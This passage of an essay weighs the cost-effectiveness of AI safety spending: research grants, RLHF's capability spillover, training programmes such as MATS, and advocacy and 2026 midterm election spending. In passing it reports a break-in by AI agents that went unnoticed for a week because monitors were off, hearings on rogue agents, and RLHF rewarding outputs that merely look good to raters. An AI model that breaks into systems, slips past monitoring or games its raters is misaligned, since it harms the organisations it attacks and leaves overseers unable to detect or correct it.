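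Experienced people are scarce too. Resolution says a shortage of researchers who could help found new organisations limits the use of funds, and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to train beginners. Its researchers also need access to the best models, but companies may withhold these from outsiders with weak security, or use them internally for months before release, a delay that company teams don't face.

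Capability researchers can use the same tools. If automation makes everyone five times as productive, the gap between safety and capability research stays as wide as before. The bet succeeds only if safety research gains more, and Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time. One obstacle it lists is that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. Until one does, the low chance that companies will adopt the research may limit the effect of any grant to theory more than the quality of the research does.

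### When safety research sells AI

Adopting safety work can also do harm by making AI systems more powerful, more useful or quicker to arrive, which is called a *capability spillover*. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Irving helped establish at OpenAI and DeepMind.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements instead of a written formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system learns to do what that model scores highly. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to define in code. The researchers were motivated by safety, because people often can't write down exactly what they want, and a powerful system trained on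 a badly written goal could be dangerous.

The method proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which was trained similarly, came out later that year, and its success set off a race among the big technology companies.

Michael Dickens's objection to Hazem's model applies well to RLHF, because work that helps sell AI can leave less time to make it safe. Another objection is that RLHF rewards whatever looks good to raters. This can hide a problem without fixing it, and a polite chatbot may make its owners overconfident.

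Christiano defended the work on RLHF in a 2023 essay. He argued that RLHF was the simplest reasonable way to make a model do what people want, and that researchers had to understand it before they could build methods for supervising systems whose work people can't check. He also argued that somebody would have developed it soon anyway, because companies badly needed models that follow instructions, and that simpler methods, such as training on examples of good answers, could have achieved much of the same result. If safety researchers had held RLHF back, he argued, progress would have come later in a faster jump, with less time to study each step.

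The dispute depends on how much sooner ChatGPT arrived because people worried about safety had worked on RLHF, and there is no way to test that. Even agreeing on a number of months wouldn't settle it, because ChatGPT brought money and rivalry into AI but also alarmed governments. Britain set up its AI safety institute within a year. The claim that others would soon have done the same work also helps Christiano less than it seems to, because it reduces the credit for any safety benefit by as much as it reduces the harm of inventing RLHF early.

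By a rough calculation, a spillover that brought powerful AI forward by five weeks would cancel the benefit of Resolution's $160 million. Under Shulman's rule, each doubling of total effort lowers the risk by 5% of its current level. With $2.4 billion already spent, $160 million is about 0.09 of a doubling, which lowers a 20% starting risk by about nine basis points. If the field's total effort doubles every year, losing five weeks would reduce that effort by the same 0.09 of a doubling.

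Five weeks is a lot for one grant. The four big technology companies spend $160 million on capital investment in less than two hours, so an ordinary safety project can't speed up the industry by adding a little more effort, though a rare invention like RLHF might. The danger therefore probably comes mostly from a few results that companies want for their products, which they also adopt fastest.

Goodfire's research on what goes on inside neural networks may not need donors. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, which could make models both safer and better. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. When a developer values research that highly, a donor who funds it adds little safety and may speed up AI development.

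Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could do harm. That risk takes an unusual form for Resolution, because tools that automate alignment research could also automate research that makes AI more powerful.

### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take the worry much further and argue that safety measures may be harmful even when they work. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip, but she would then fall from higher up and die instead of breaking a few bones, so she is better off without it.

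Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which four premises lead to an implausible conclusion that is surprisingly hard to escape. The first is that AI will sooner or later suffer a serious failure, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go. The third is that safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it happens. The fourth is that nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. If all four are true, people should stop making AI safer.

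One response is to deny that failure is certain. If the chance of a failure is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 37%, and through five centuries less than 1%. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of a failure is only about 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk can keep falling like that, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment. Each step closer to perfection is also harder than the last, while causing damage doesn't take such precision. These are good reasons to expect a failure, but they don't make one certain.

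Some uncertainty doesn't defeat the argument, though. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI will certainly cause a failure that kills one million people. With the measure, there is a 50% chance of no failure and a 50% chance of one that kills ten million. The measure looks worse because it raises expected deaths from one million to five million.

That comparison leaves out what happens after the first failure. A fall ends the climb, but AI companies can carry on after an accident. If they do, the larger failure may still come, and the early one adds to the deaths. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that one should save it, although the first attack would then hit the town and be bigger. But they argue that AI is less clear-cut, because a small disaster might make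 a later one less likely.

A small AI disaster might help prevent a larger one if people learned from it or stopped developing AI. Critics suggest that people could learn from failures, but Cappelen and colleagues answer that human and organisational limits make it nearly impossible to keep up with AI. If they are right, letting a small disaster happen would do little to prevent a large one. If they are wrong, people could also learn from tests and near misses in which nobody dies. The strongest version of the argument for letting a small disaster happen is that only a real disaster would frighten governments into stopping AI development.

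The Hugging Face break-in gives that version some support. It killed nobody, so it falls far short of their definition of a failure, but it led to a pause in training, promises of outside scrutiny and new interest in legislation. If OpenAI's monitors had been running, its security team might have dealt with an internal alert, and the public might never have heard of it. But some of the paused research was resuming by late August, and by November OpenAI was offering outsiders less access than Altman had promised. A small failure seems to lead to some caution for a few months, which is too little benefit to justify 10,000 deaths.

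People also learned from the break-in only because they found out about it. OpenAI did not notice for a week, and investigators understood what the agents were after only when they read the agents' messages. Work that detects and explains failures is therefore unlike chalk, because it turns small failures into warnings. RLHF is closer to chalk, since it removed much of the bad behaviour that would have kept customers away. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and become dangerous sooner. They look more favourably on measures that also limit the damage, like handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall.

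## Training and recruiting safety researchers

Money for safety research achieves little without researchers, so funders also pay for courses, fellowships, university groups and conferences that bring people into the field. Coefficient Giving's team for this work gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and now focuses mostly on AI. Asya Bergal, who works on that team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on safety for the rest of their career, you have almost doubled your own lifetime contribution. Funders who pay for people also don't have to guess which line of research will succeed, because researchers can change direction as they learn.

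The argument for training safety researchers works only if the trainees would not have entered the field anyway, stay in it, do relevant work, and finish training early enough for that work to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme trains 100 people. If a quarter of them would not otherwise have entered the field, 80% of those stay, and half of those who stay do relevant work, the programme has added ten useful researchers.

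### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned models that quantify all four conditions. They measure benefit in *quality-adjusted research years* (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work on adversarial robustness, done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Adversarial robustness work makes AI systems harder to fool with doctored inputs.

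The Center scales other work up or down from there. A professor's year counts as ten scientist's years, and an engineer's or PhD student's as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, counts ten times as much as adversarial robustness, and much other AI research counts as zero. For each participant, the model adds up the years of a career:

QARYs = type of researcher × ability × sum over the years of (time spent × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

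The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

The programme that came out best was an evening social at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with a budget of $5,200. The figures in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) imply about 300 attendees, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. Because many were professors, the average attendee was worth 2.2 scientists. The Center guessed that the social would raise the relevance of their later research by about 0.05. It also valued research a year from now 20% below research today, which, with smaller allowances for productivity and for people leaving AI, shrinks a 60-year career to the equivalent of about 4.3 years. So:

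300 × 2.2 × 0.05 × 4.3 ≈ 140 QARYs

The published figure, without my rounding of the inputs, would be 150, or 29,000 QARYs per million dollars.

Raising everyone's relevance by 0.05 is the same as persuading one attendee in 200 to switch permanently from irrelevant work to research on trojans, so the top place in the ranking depends on whether a party redirects one or two careers. The Center based the 0.05 on practitioners' impressions, which its staff then adjusted. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that this method is not robust and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

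For comparison, the Center modelled paying one exceptional scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year. It assumed the scientist would have ten times the average ability and do work ten times as relevant, which gives 100 QARYs, or 84 after the discounts.

| Programme | For | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | Professionals | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | Professionals | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
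| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | Professionals | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends | Undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One top scientist for a year | Direct funding | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Group at a top university | Students | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One top PhD student for five years | Direct funding | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course on safety | Undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
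| Atlas Fellowship | High school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

Atlas does badly partly because it was expensive and its students were young, but also because the models include only the benefits to technical safety research, and Atlas had broader aims. The social would lose its lead if it had a large budget, because a conference has a limited number of people to invite.

The order of the programmes also depends on how much more one values research done now than research done later. At a discount rate of 20% a year, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, which is roughly when a student now entering the third year of university would finish a PhD. If one instead thinks that research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later researchers can study more advanced systems, a research year today is worth less than a quarter of one eight years from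 now. Student programmes then look much better, and the undergraduate stipends rank first. The three professional programmes keep the same order at any discount rate because they all affect research immediately.

The Center justified the 20% discount by the growth of the field, since a researcher has more influence on a field of three people than on one of 300. The field has since grown faster than that discount implies, from roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, the latest count, or about 40% a year. Someone who arrives a year later therefore joins a field 40% larger, which by the Center's reasoning supports a discount of nearly 30%. About 500 of the 1,100 do non-technical work, such as policy, which has zero value in the models.

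### What became of the trainees

The best-documented programme is MATS, which pairs people new to safety research with experienced mentors in Berkeley and London for about 12 weeks. MATS has had more than 527 trainees since late 2021, according to its *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied for 120 places.

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The average cost is probably higher. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025, or about $100,000 for each of the roughly 200 fellows MATS takes in a year. But part of that money may pay for later cohorts and for extensions of six to twelve months.

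By Kidd's count, 80% of people who took part in MATS before 2025 now work on AI safety, and 10% have founded a safety organisation or team. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Another alumnus, Jesse Hoogland, runs Timaeus, which started with $143,000 in 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution. If a few founders account for most of the benefit, it is hard to judge the programme's value from its average alumnus. But people tell these stories because the organisations succeeded, and Hobbhahn had begun safety research on a grant before joining MATS.

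None of these figures has a comparison group, and people chosen over 2,000 other applicants might well have found safety jobs without the programme. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 123 replied, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets the job.

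MATS could learn more from its own applications. In 2026, the roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants to its main research track went on to the final stage. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff must have been very similar, so comparing their jobs two years later would show how much reaching the final stage affected those jobs.

In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed a few hundred people in or near the field about what had influenced their careers. Bergal reports that 60% named a programme Coefficient Giving funded among their four biggest influences. University groups came up most often, at 25%. This is decent evidence that programmes influence people, but the survey mostly left out those who went through a programme and then did something else. Some respondents might also have made the same career choices without a programme they named as important.

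80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that itself receives money from Coefficient Giving, says in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot Impact's 7,000 students now have full-time safety jobs. It estimates that if the courses deserve credit for only a tenth of those careers, that is still about 100. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and the 1,000 is hard to reconcile with a field of 1,100 people. Either the field has grown a lot since 2025 or BlueDot counts more kinds of jobs. More than one programme can also count the same person, since about a fifth of the alumni of nine leading fellowships had done more than one.

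The estimate for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams, is lower. Only four participants reported that the camp had turned them towards safety research when they weren't already heading there. That is 1.6% of all 249 participants, assuming the camp converted nobody who skipped the survey, and a more likely figure is 5% to 10%. But the camp is cheap. A commenter on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* assumes $30,000 and ten QARYs per new researcher, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars, about the same as the undergraduate stipends. Ten QARYs is generous, since a whole career of average work on adversarial robustness comes to only about four.

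### Training is cheap, but researchers aren't

QARYs don't translate directly into a lower probability of catastrophe, but Shulman's rule allows a rough conversion. If each doubling of the field cuts the risk by a relative 5%, and the risk starts at 20%, then adding one person to a field of 1,100 lowers it by about 0.13 basis points. Suppose that 80% of MATS fellows work in safety and a quarter of those would not have done so otherwise. Every five fellows then add one researcher, at a cost of about $204,000. This is a reduction of about 640 basis points per billion dollars, compared with the 50 that the same rule gives for safety spending in general.

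Most of the difference disappears once the cost includes the new researcher's salary. At $300,000 a year for ten years, the total cost is $3.2 million and the rate falls to about 40 basis points per billion. Training is therefore a bargain mainly when money for salaries is going unspent for lack of good people, or when the salary comes from someone who would not otherwise have spent it on safety.

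Experienced people are scarce in AI safety, but beginners may not be. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will go through research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number who did technical safety work in 2025. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire only people who need little supervision, even when they have the money to hire more. Another beginner adds little in that situation, while an experienced manager could make several beginners useful.

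The field is also short of people to run its organizations and programs. Research fellowships account for 2,000 fellows, and other fellowships for only about 300. One policy institute received thousands of applications for its fellowship but only a few from qualified candidates for a job helping to run it. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

### Trainees who join capability teams

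Someone who learns to run experiments on large models can use that skill to make them more powerful. By a rough count, about 30 of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Someone replying for MATS in the discussion under Bergal's post said that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. A reader had calculated a ratio of more than 30 to one from the 2024 alumni survey. The two figures may use different definitions, but they give no reason to think the problem is shrinking.

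The main defence of training programmes is that capability research is already so large that one more person hardly changes it. With 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sent 500 people to each side would improve the ratio of capability to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1. In its reply, MATS suggests that one extra safety researcher may make up for 100 extra capability researchers. If a programme sends eight people into safety for every one it sends into capabilities, it does harm only if a capability researcher does more than eight times as much damage as a safety researcher does good.

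That defence assumes that the ratio matters most. If the absolute speed of AI development matters more, the 500 capability researchers still do damage. Job titles can also be a poor guide to who advances capabilities, since researchers motivated by safety developed RLHF.

A harsher version of the objection is that early efforts to interest people in AI risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those efforts caused the race, they may have done more harm than all the later training has done good. Bergal replies that they also created the movement of people worried about catastrophe, and that without it the world would have faced the same dangers less prepared, but nobody can test that. Bergal's other reply, which is stronger for a funder deciding today, is that so much money and talent now goes into AI that new recruits can speed it up far less than the early ones did.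 A funder can also choose between programmes by looking at where their alumni go.

### Whether training is too slow

One commenter on Bergal's post expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and guesses that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal agrees that this is a concern for high school students, but says that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. MATS reports that 61% of the 36 fellows in the extension phase of its spring 2024 programme worked full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing. This fits Bergal's claim, though the fellows were a select group who had already spent months on research.

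If human safety research becomes worthless in three years, a programme that redirects working scientists today would keep about half of its modelled value, because the Center's discount rate already treats research in distant years as nearly worthless. A programme whose students need eight years to finish a PhD would lose almost all of its value. The Center's student group would keep some value, because some of its members are already PhD students.

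Automation also changes which skills are worth teaching. Employers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. The employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people who can choose good questions and judge the answers. Those skills usually take longer to learn than running experiments, and some employers already find a three-month fellowship too short to tell who has them.

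## Policy research, advocacy and political spending

Safety researchers can show that a model needs monitoring but can't force a company to pay for it. A government can, and donors can make it more likely to do so. They can pay researchers to work out what a law should require, and advocates to draft the text, take it to legislators and answer objections. They can also make it politically risky to ignore the proposal, by changing what voters think or by spending on elections.

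Donors now pay for AI policy research, advocacy and election campaigns. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for policy work in countries other than the United States and China. The Tarbell Center, a nonprofit close to the safety movement, will spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026). The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online videos and similar content (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Election spending is newer and much larger. Public First, a political network that wants stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms.

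### The value of a campaign

Multiplying the steps works for a campaign as it does for a research grant:

fall in risk = change in chance of adoption × chance of enforcement × fall in risk if enforced

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht describes it as a more enforceable federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, with more money for the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development, a step known as preemption that the industry has long wanted.

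Suppose a $10 million campaign raises the chance that Congress passes the act by two percentage points, and the chance of serious enforcement is 50%. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the enforced act would remove a hundredth of it, or 20 basis points. Then:

0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2 basis points

That comes to 20 basis points per billion dollars, less than half the 50 that Shulman's rule gives for safety spending in general. But all three inputs are guesses. The campaign might add between half a point and five points to the chance of adoption. The chance of enforcement might be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Risk could fall by one basis point or by 100, or it could rise.

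As with safety research, the last term is the least known, because there is no past catastrophe to check it against. The state laws that the act builds on also require fairly little. According to Lawfare, New York's RAISE Act and SB 1047, an earlier California bill, were written to require companies to publish a safety plan and act reasonably, but not to adopt any particular safeguard. Such a law might have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face break-in sooner, but it probably wouldn't have made OpenAI run its monitors on an internal test, which might have stopped the attack.

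Preemption makes the term even harder to estimate, because the federal act would replace state laws. If state laws would remove 15 basis points of risk anyway, a federal law that removes 20 reduces risk by only five more. If state laws would have removed more risk than the federal act, the act would increase risk overall.

Safety advocates disagreed about roughly this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, rejected the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht reads this as a bet that public concern will grow and Congress will later offer a better deal. Suppose the draft would remove five basis points of risk beyond what state laws do, and a better law would remove 20. Blocking the draft is then right if the better law has more than a 25% chance of arriving in time. Leicht liked the draft and had earlier argued for such a bargain in *A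 Preemption Deal Worth Making*, though he concedes that the draft was unlikely to pass anyway. His main worry, which the formula leaves out, is that other politicians who care about safety will conclude that compromising leads to attack ads.

LawAI, which studies AI law, argues against waiting to pass a statute for advanced AI. Without one, it says, the government has had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and the affected company got no due process.

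### A state law and a White House accord

New York's RAISE Act is fairly good evidence that advocates have influence. The version the state legislature passed covered AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the bill required them to publish security protocols, report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, and make sure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The legislature passed it in 2025, so the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 cannot explain the vote. Public concern was also less prominent then, and much of the industry opposed the bill.

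That leaves the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, and the people who helped him as the most likely explanation, although no published account separates their contributions. The industry seems to have had some influence too. An industry-funded committee spent $118,350 opposing Bores's campaign for Congress, and soon after the ads began the governor was considering a weaker version of the bill, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The ads may not have been the reason, since companies can also lobby a governor directly. The governor later signed a version of the bill. Advocates may have succeeded partly because the bill required so little, in which case they made it more likely to be adopted by having it do less to reduce risk.

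The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced on 29 September 2026, owes much more to the companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, citing a person familiar with the events. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that Zuckerberg had sat next to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, where the two discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped recruit the other companies.

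Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. They agreed to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that none of these commitments is legally enforceable.

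Six weeks earlier, in August, Zuckerberg had told Trump that he opposed a stronger plan, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of reporting by Politico. The plan was for a body like FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulator, to test advanced models before their release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it, while David Sacks offered a voluntary alternative.

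No report of the accord's origins credits a safety group with any of the text. Groups such as METR and Apollo had shown that outsiders can examine a company's models, which made the auditing clause easier to write. The companies wanted to offer something because of the break-ins by AI agents and the public mood, and the accord is voluntary because that suited their interests.

The accord's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Outside audits are better than no commitments, but the accord may have increased the risk if it reduced pressure on the White House to create a regulator. A donor who counts every commitment as a success for the safety movement would overlook that possibility.

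### A resignation and a book

Opinion polls after the Hugging Face break-in look like strong evidence that incidents build public support for government action on AI without any spending on advocacy. The blogger Zvi reproduces autumn 2026 findings by the pollster David Shor that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that large majorities in both parties want the government to act immediately.

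But the timing better fits the public resignation of an industry insider named Coxon, whose post about it went viral. Shor found that in the week after the resignation, the importance voters attach to AI rose as much as it had in the whole previous year. The break-in had happened months earlier. It may have prepared people to take the resignation seriously, but a chart of one trend can't separate the effects of the two events. Much of the worry also predated both. In February, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cited a Pew survey in which 58% of adults feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. The main change in the autumn was how much people cared about AI, and even then it ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

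The congressman is Greg Casar, who Zvi says was persuaded of the danger by Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most advocates can't show such a direct link between their work and a politician's views. But Casar is one of 535 members of Congress, and Zvi shares the book's concerns. To estimate the book's effect, we would need to know what Casar would have done after the break-in and the resignation if he had never read it. Many colleagues who had presumably not read it also became interested that autumn. Soares had planned to meet one representative in Washington and ended up meeting about six, who asked him how much time was left and what they should do.

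Soares got those meetings because of events, but the representatives had somebody to ask because the book and years of advocacy had made him known. The same was true of a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, where the witnesses included the president of METR and the head of Apollo. When an outcome requires two causes together, their separate effects can add up to more than the total effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress has a 5% chance of passing a strong law with neither advocates nor an incident, 7% with advocates alone, 12% with an incident alone and 25% with both. Advocates then add 2 percentage points if there is no incident and 13 if there is one. If advocates are already at work, an incident adds 18. Together they add only 20 points, so advocates can't be credited with 13 and the incident with 18. A donor who must decide before knowing whether an incident will happen,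 and who puts the chance at 50%, should expect advocacy to add 7.5 points, the average of 2 and 13.

The head of the French think tank CeSIA argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that waiting for a disaster to persuade governments is a poor plan, because people who have never heard the argument about losing control of AI won't see a given incident as evidence for it. When Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, the announcement may have done more to raise politicians' awareness of cyber risk than every civil society group combined. But the officials CeSIA met considered only the cybersecurity risk, and some asked whether it was just hype.

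### Researchers and advocates

If preparation matters this much, funders may be spending too little on advocates. The head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, argued this in a 2025 series of posts that includes *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*. The series claims that AI safety funders favour research because their own staff are researchers, and supports this with a count of the grant evaluators at five large funders.

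Only one of the funders' own staff clearly had a background in political advocacy. The count reaches five advocates by adding five borderline cases at half each and ten people with a little political experience at 15% each. With similar weighting, it includes 19 academic-style researchers, or almost four for every advocate. The ratio depends heavily on these weights, because the clear cases alone are 15 researchers and one advocate. In US AI governance as a whole, there are between 3 and 3.6 researchers per advocate.

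These ratios don't prove that funders are biased, because a funder with good reasons to prefer research would also hire researchers. The series was also written with an obvious grievance, since Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund CAIP. The head of CeSIA, which also does advocacy, admits the conflict of interest but thinks the ratio should be one advocate per researcher, or even three.

In a simple model, 1% more research raises the value of the whole effort by half a percent, and so does 1% more advocacy. The best split is then half and half, and moving to it from the present 3.6 researchers per advocate would raise the total value by about a fifth. That gain is well worth having, but modest for an error that the critics consider disastrous. The present ratio would be the best one only if 1% more research did 3.6 times as much good as 1% more advocacy.

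The advocates' strongest evidence is that many policy ideas go unused. The CAIP series lists eleven policies that academics had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to legislators. The US government's AI plan includes DNA synthesis screening, which means checking orders of genetic material for dangerous sequences, but the government still doesn't require it. Industry also has far more access to officials. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

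The argument for doing the research first is that laws are hard to undo. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, worries that acting early would lock in the wrong rules, and thinks the US government is incompetent enough that light regulation is safer. The head of CeSIA replies that this depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is, and that if the chance is close to 50%, doing nothing is riskier than passing a clumsy law. But even someone very worried needs to know whether a given law would help. Leicht, who is sympathetic to regulation, says the safety movement has no stable demand and no clearly best policy, so it could win in Congress and still fail to make AI safer.

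Both sides are partly right. The least certain term in the formula is how much a law would reduce risk if it were enforced. A researcher could reduce that uncertainty by taking a draft bill and checking, clause by clause, whether it would have changed what OpenAI did before the July break-in. That would be much more useful than another general paper on why unregulated AI is dangerous.

Evidence on persuasion is also discouraging for advocates. Deep canvassing, in which a trained volunteer talks to someone on the doorstep for about ten minutes, is among the best-tested methods. It shifts attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. Brief contact during a campaign has almost no effect on how people vote. The head of CeSIA infers that one meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing, and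 that funders should pay several groups to repeat the same message. One could equally infer that advocacy is expensive for what it achieves.

Encouraging cases include Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of members of parliament and set off a series of hearings on superintelligence. Forty members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. But AI improved enormously over those years, and that would have got politicians talking even without advocates.

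### The 2026 midterms

Both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily on the midterms through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and two Los Angeles Times reports, the later titled *'I got crushed'* (2026).

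| Network | What it wants | Money | Known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | Over $63M spent | $20M from Anthropic; many donors undisclosed |
| Leading the Future | One light federal standard | At least $54M spent, of $140M committed | $100M tied to a venture capital firm; $25M from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife |
| Meta's committees | Influence on state elections | $65M planned | Meta |

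These sums are large for a single issue but not for American politics. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Employees of AI companies, especially Anthropic, also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* points out that direct gifts help a campaign in ways super PAC spending can't.

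Ten of the 17 candidates Public First supported won, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future supported. Neither success rate measures the money's effect on the results. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win without its help. Its riskier spending went badly, including $4.1 million for a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, where few people vote and advertising has more effect per dollar. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending was in contested general-election races. If safety money decided any race, it was probably the North Carolina primary of Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She was among Public First's main beneficiaries and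 won narrowly.

The most expensive test was Bores's own congressional primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, almost a quarter of its midterm money, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start.

Donors can't count on the support of a candidate they helped elect, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out for state AI regulations that its donors oppose. By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and politicians may worry more about those voters than about donors.

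Blocking AI regulation in Congress is easier than passing it, which favours the industry. A bill has to pass both houses, get 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and avoid a veto, so a minority can block or dilute it. Ten new or returning members who favour regulation can introduce bills and question witnesses, but they cannot pass anything alone.

Election results also don't measure the effect that matters most to the donors. Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, explains that the ads are meant to teach politicians that one position brings money and the other brings attacks. The ads seldom mention AI because they aren't meant to persuade voters about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* reports political consultants' view that this basically worked for crypto in 2024. If this works for AI, frightened legislators will not introduce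 bills they otherwise would have, and nobody can count those bills.

### Leicht's flood

Leicht warned in July 2026 that much more safety money is coming. He expects employees of AI companies to be rich soon from the share sales. Many of them want to influence policy, but they will find only a few organisations able to take the money. In his view, sending it through those few would make "AI safety" an easy target, because opponents could raise money against it and every race the money was spent on would become a fight about AI. He thinks the opponents wouldn't have to match the spending. The Manhattan primary fits that view, since Leading the Future spent $8 million to Public First's $15 million and was on the winning side. But Lasher was ahead anyway, so the race is weak evidence that the smaller sum cancelled out the larger one.

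Leicht's remedy is to create many separate organisations with different politics and demands. A Republican worried about national security and a left-wing critic of big companies could then both support safety without taking money from the same people. He thinks donors should say early what they would support, so that experienced political operatives have time to build something. Funders would have to accept that they can't control these operatives' tactics. Leicht advises the Astralis call for proposals, so he has some stake in spreading money more widely.

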